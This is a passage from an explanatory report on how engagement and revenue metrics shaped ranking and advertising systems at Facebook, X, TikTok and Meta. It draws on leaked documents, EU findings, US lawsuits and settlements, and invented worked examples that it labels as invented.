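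Publishers and political parties complained to Facebook about the change. Jonah Peretti, who ran the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, wrote to the company that the system rewarded divisive posts, citing a BuzzFeed list about things white people say that had drawn 16,000 comments. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that European political parties had complained too. One Polish party's team said the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. That figure is the party's own description, not a count of its posts, but parties had little to gain by telling Facebook they had become more negative.

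Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 the company stopped using predicted reshares to boost posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced MSI, the proxy that the change was meant to correct.

The weight on the angry reaction has the best-documented history. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same leak, reports that Facebook lowered it from five likes to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. After the last cut, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content while their activity on Facebook was unaffected, so the feared trade-off between engagement and quality did not exist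 for this weight.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed and that a ranking change did not cause them. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook engineering executive, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways and that a team works to limit this. The leaked point system needs only a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and the published accounts do not say that Facebook trained the feed by reinforcement learning.

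### The weights X has published

Twitter, as X was then called, published the weights of its ranking formula in 2023. Each one multiplies the predicted probability of a reaction.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 |
| Block, mute or "show less often" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

One more percentage point of reply probability raises the score as much as 27 more points of like probability, so a reply is worth 27 likes at the margin, as many readers concluded. But replies are much rarer than likes, and Twitter's documentation explained that engineers had originally set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally to the average score. If 5% of viewers like a typical post and 0.03% get the author to reply, likes add 0.025 to the score and author replies add 0.0225. A large weight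 therefore does not by itself show that Twitter valued arguments above approval.

A post that provokes far more replies than usual still gains a lot, and the formula treats angry and friendly replies the same. The Twitter user survey described earlier found angrier political posts in the ranked feed, but it cannot link them to a particular weight. According to the documentation, engineers had periodically adjusted the weights to improve the platform's metrics, so the values applied only at one point in time.

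The code that X released in January 2026 omitted the numerical weights, so outsiders can no longer repeat the calculation above. Twitter had presented the first release as a step towards transparency. Neither version uses reinforcement learning in the published ranking step.

### TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission challenged TikTok's use of engagement to decide what to show people. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*.

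The signals at issue include watching and liking. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing of, for instance, weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest. Someone who watches such a video to the end out of worry produces the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

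Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials mentioned the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos may look harmless one at a time. This kind of harm comes from the sequence of videos, so a feed that scores each video separately can miss it, and removing individual videos does not solve the problem.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said the tests did not require access to the exact algorithm. The Commission is keeping its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers cannot yet check them.

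Martin lists three TikTok safeguards that the Commission considers inadequate. In its view, the "dispersion" techniques meant to vary the feed are ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. A system that adds up signals could produce the last failure. If each completed video added 1 point to a topic's score and "not interested" subtracted 5 (invented numbers), five more completed videos would cancel the request. TikTok's actual rule is not public.

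*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk report that TikTok published in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the report, TikTok describes a problem it calls "Concentrated Content". It accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even when every video is allowed.

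The report nevertheless gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards. It supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removals don't show whether it works. TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by how they change people's feeds.

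The report also does not state how much repetition TikTok allows. A rule that only prevented two sad videos in a row would still allow every second video to be sad, so a user who watched 200 videos a day could see 100 sad ones.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

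This was the Commission's third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok told Gizmodo that those findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The second concerned the protection of minors.

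The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, which it proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A feed that gave 95% of the weight to viewing time and 5% to stated interests would not rely solely on engagement, but it might behave almost the same as one that did.

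The findings do not establish whether TikTok uses reinforcement learning. A system that ranks videos by viewing time, as predicted by a supervised model, would also recommend more of what someone has watched. The Commission does not need to prove that the system changed anyone's preferences, an effect studied in simulations, because harmful repetition can occur without such a change.

### A safety change withheld to measure engagement

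TikTok used engagement to judge a safeguard. In 2021 the company changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version in a test that lasted up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how much people use the app. These details come from a confidential company document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026, as summarised in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

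One user in the group without the change was a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The company reviewed the 7,563 videos the boy had seen in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles that did not break its rules, and that almost 10% broke them. TikTok concluded that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

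In August two US senators demanded the full document and asked why the test had included minors, according to Reddick's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (2026). New York's attorney general then added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, the company confirmed in court that some users may keep "the original experience" during tests, but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work.

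The reply is partly fair, because a company that never used a holdout group could not tell whether its safeguards worked. But researchers who test a treatment for a serious risk usually measure the risk itself and stop early if the results are clear. TikTok reportedly wanted to know whether the safeguard reduced engagement, which made engagement a guardrail metric for a safety change. It is not clear from the sources whether reinforcement learning was used to train either version of the feed.

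New York also alleges a second set of tests, involving "Algo Refresh", a tool that lets people reset their recommendations, for instance to escape unwanted content. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who used the tool, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. The company then compared them with people who had the working version, to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed.

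According to New York's complaint, a product manager objected in an internal chat that the refresh feature was about "transparency and control" and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". Users in the placebo group had explicitly told the system what they wanted, so the alleged test ignored the kind of signal that the Commission wants TikTok to use. The complaint adds that even the working version reset the feed only temporarily, which fits the Commission's finding that refreshing helps only briefly. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

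### Time limits in the American settlements

The largest US case over platform design in 2026 went to trial in August in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of harming children. Less than ten days later, before a verdict, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

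ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook, subject to the court's approval. Meta also agreed to restrict late-night access. In reinforcement learning terms, the two-hour limit constrains use but does not change the reward. A ranker could still choose whatever best holds a teenager's attention within the two hours, so the limit caps total exposure but does not by itself change what the feed shows.

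The two-hour daily limit reduces what a policy rewarded for minutes watched gains from its most absorbing videos, because holding a user's attention past the limit adds no reward that day. It has no such effect for a teenager who would have stopped after 90 minutes anyway.

Such a limit could be less effective if teenagers moved to another app. The settlement partly addresses this, because $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on whether TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, commit to similar changes and comparable contributions. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for up to $300 million and agreed to change how its platform works for teenagers there. Commission officials told Martin that the Alabama agreement deals with the recommendation system in less depth than their own case does.

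### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Revenue is the metric that best explains the documented failures in advertising. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in another internal document that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

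Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose the systems accurately give each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Meta would ban none of them, although about 900 would be frauds. A 90% threshold would ban all 1,000, including about 100 honest businesses, so choosing a threshold means weighing missed fraud against wrongful bans. Meta also has a financial reason to keep the threshold high, because bans reduce its revenue and the victims' losses do not.

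Meta applied "penalty bids" to suspicious advertisers below the threshold, which made it more expensive for them to win an auction. In an invented example, a scammer bids $5 per click with a click-through rate of 1%, and the best competing advertisement is worth 2 cents per impression. Without a penalty, the scammer's advertisement is worth 5 cents per impression and wins at $2 per click, the lowest price that would beat the competitor. If Meta halves the bid when ranking the advertisements, the scammer's is worth 2.5 cents and still wins, but the price rises to $4 per click. It would lose to a competitor worth 3 cents. Meta therefore blocks some scams with the penalty and earns more per click from the others.

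Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that in tests the penalty had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. This supports Meta's claim that the penalty was meant to deter scams, but does not show that it was as effective as a ban.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. That was about $135 million for the first half of 2025. If scams and banned goods did bring in 10% of revenue, the limit would let the team remove only about one sixty-seventh of that revenue. This is a constraint of the kind described earlier, because the team could reduce fraud only while the lost revenue stayed within the limit.

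Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents partly support him. They set a goal of cutting the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger fall than a 0.15% limit would permit unless other advertisers replaced the lost revenue. Stone also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. User reports are an imperfect measure, since people who do not realise they have been cheated do not report it.

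Personalisation can make the problem worse. According to the documents, people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. The Commission criticises the same inference in TikTok's feed, and here it exposes the people most likely to fall for fraud to more of it.

On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported in *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* that the platform itself had gamed a metric. Regulators in Japan had been searching Meta's public library of advertisements to judge how common scams were. Meta's staff found out which search terms mattered, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone replied that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform, so users benefit. That is true of each deleted advertisement, but if the searches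 find only a small share of the scams, the regulators' measure can improve much faster than users' experience.

Reuters does not attribute any of this to reinforcement learning. An ordinary auction with a fraud classifier, a high threshold and a revenue target would produce the same results.

### Fake leads and claimed installs

Many businesses advertise to collect *leads*, the contact details of possible customers. An automated campaign often counts each completed form as a conversion and looks for the cheapest ones. Bots and paid form-fillers can supply them at very low prices. Take an advertiser with $1,000 to spend on two sources (the numbers are invented):

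| | Search results | Partner apps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per form | $40 | $8 |
| Share of forms from real people | 80% | 5% |
| Forms for $1,000 | 25 | 125 |
| Real leads for $1,000 | 20 | about 6 |

A bidder rewarded for forms would spend its whole budget on the partner apps, and the reported cost per lead would fall by 80%. The additional forms from the apps would also give its prediction model more examples of supposed conversions, so the bidder would become better at targeting fake leads.

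The evidence of fake leads in Google's and Meta's automated campaigns consists mainly of advertisers' complaints on forums and in the trade press. These complaints cannot show how common the problem is or which learning method was used, and an advertiser may call a lead fake when the person has only lost interest. Google advises businesses to report which leads became customers so that its bidding can aim for those. This brings the reward closer to the advertiser's goal, but a small company may get too few sales for a bidder to learn from.

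Court cases document a related fraud better. Uber paid advertising networks for installations of its app, and the network that reported the last click before an installation got the credit. In a 2017 suit against its advertising agency, Fetch Media, Uber alleged that networks had reported enormous numbers of fake clicks. If a network claims that a million people clicked, it is paid for any of them who later install the app on their own. Fetch called the allegations unsubstantiated.

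Kevin Frisch, who had run this part of Uber's marketing, later said that the company cut $100 million of its $150 million annual advertising spending and saw almost no change in installations. The cut was not a randomised experiment, and his account does not separate fake clicks from real advertisements shown to people who would have installed the app anyway. A bidder rewarded for credited installations would have bought both. It is not known whether any of the networks used reinforcement learning.

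### Automated tools that overspend

An automated campaign can exceed its budget or waste money while staying within it. Google's daily spending rule, described earlier, is a published policy, not a malfunction. In April 2023, many Facebook advertisers found that their campaigns had spent a day's budget within hours at unusually high prices. Meta confirmed a technical fault and said it had fixed it.

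Advertisers described similar episodes in 2024 to The Verge, a technology news site. The co-founder of one marketing agency said that Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns had spent about three-quarters of two clients' daily budgets within a few hours. The advertisements cost roughly ten times as much as usual to show and brought in almost no sales. Meta said it had fixed some technical problems and was looking into other reports.

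This pattern resembles the early overspending by Alibaba's bidder, but a broken price estimate or a fault in the pacing software would look the same to an advertiser who sees only hourly spending and sales. The only accounts of the 2024 episodes come from advertisers, apart from a short reply by Meta. Meta has not published the reward behind Advantage+ or said whether a learned policy set those bids.

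### From documents to causes

Internal documents are good evidence of what staff measured and told their managers, but they seldom prove that a reward caused the harm that followed. The political parties on Facebook had other reasons to become more negative in 2018 and 2019, and the boy in New York might have searched for sad videos under any algorithm. His viewing history shows what the feed delivered to him, but not what the safer version would have delivered or whether that would have changed what happened.

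Facebook's change to the weight of the angry reaction comes closest to isolating a cause, because staff altered only that weight and compared what people saw. But the journalists saw a summary of the result, not the data. TikTok's withheld safeguard could provide stronger evidence. New York alleges, Novak Jones reports, that TikTok chose the affected users at random. If so, comparing them with everyone else would measure the safeguard's average effect. With 15 million people in the smaller group, even a tiny difference in exposure to self-harm content would be detectable.

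Unlike an outside auditor, a court can order a company to hand over such data. Meta's settlement ended the Oakland trial before a jury could weigh the evidence, and New York's case against TikTok is still pending. To find out whether reinforcement learning contributed, the lawyers would also need the training objective and a comparison with an ordinary ranker that used the same signals.
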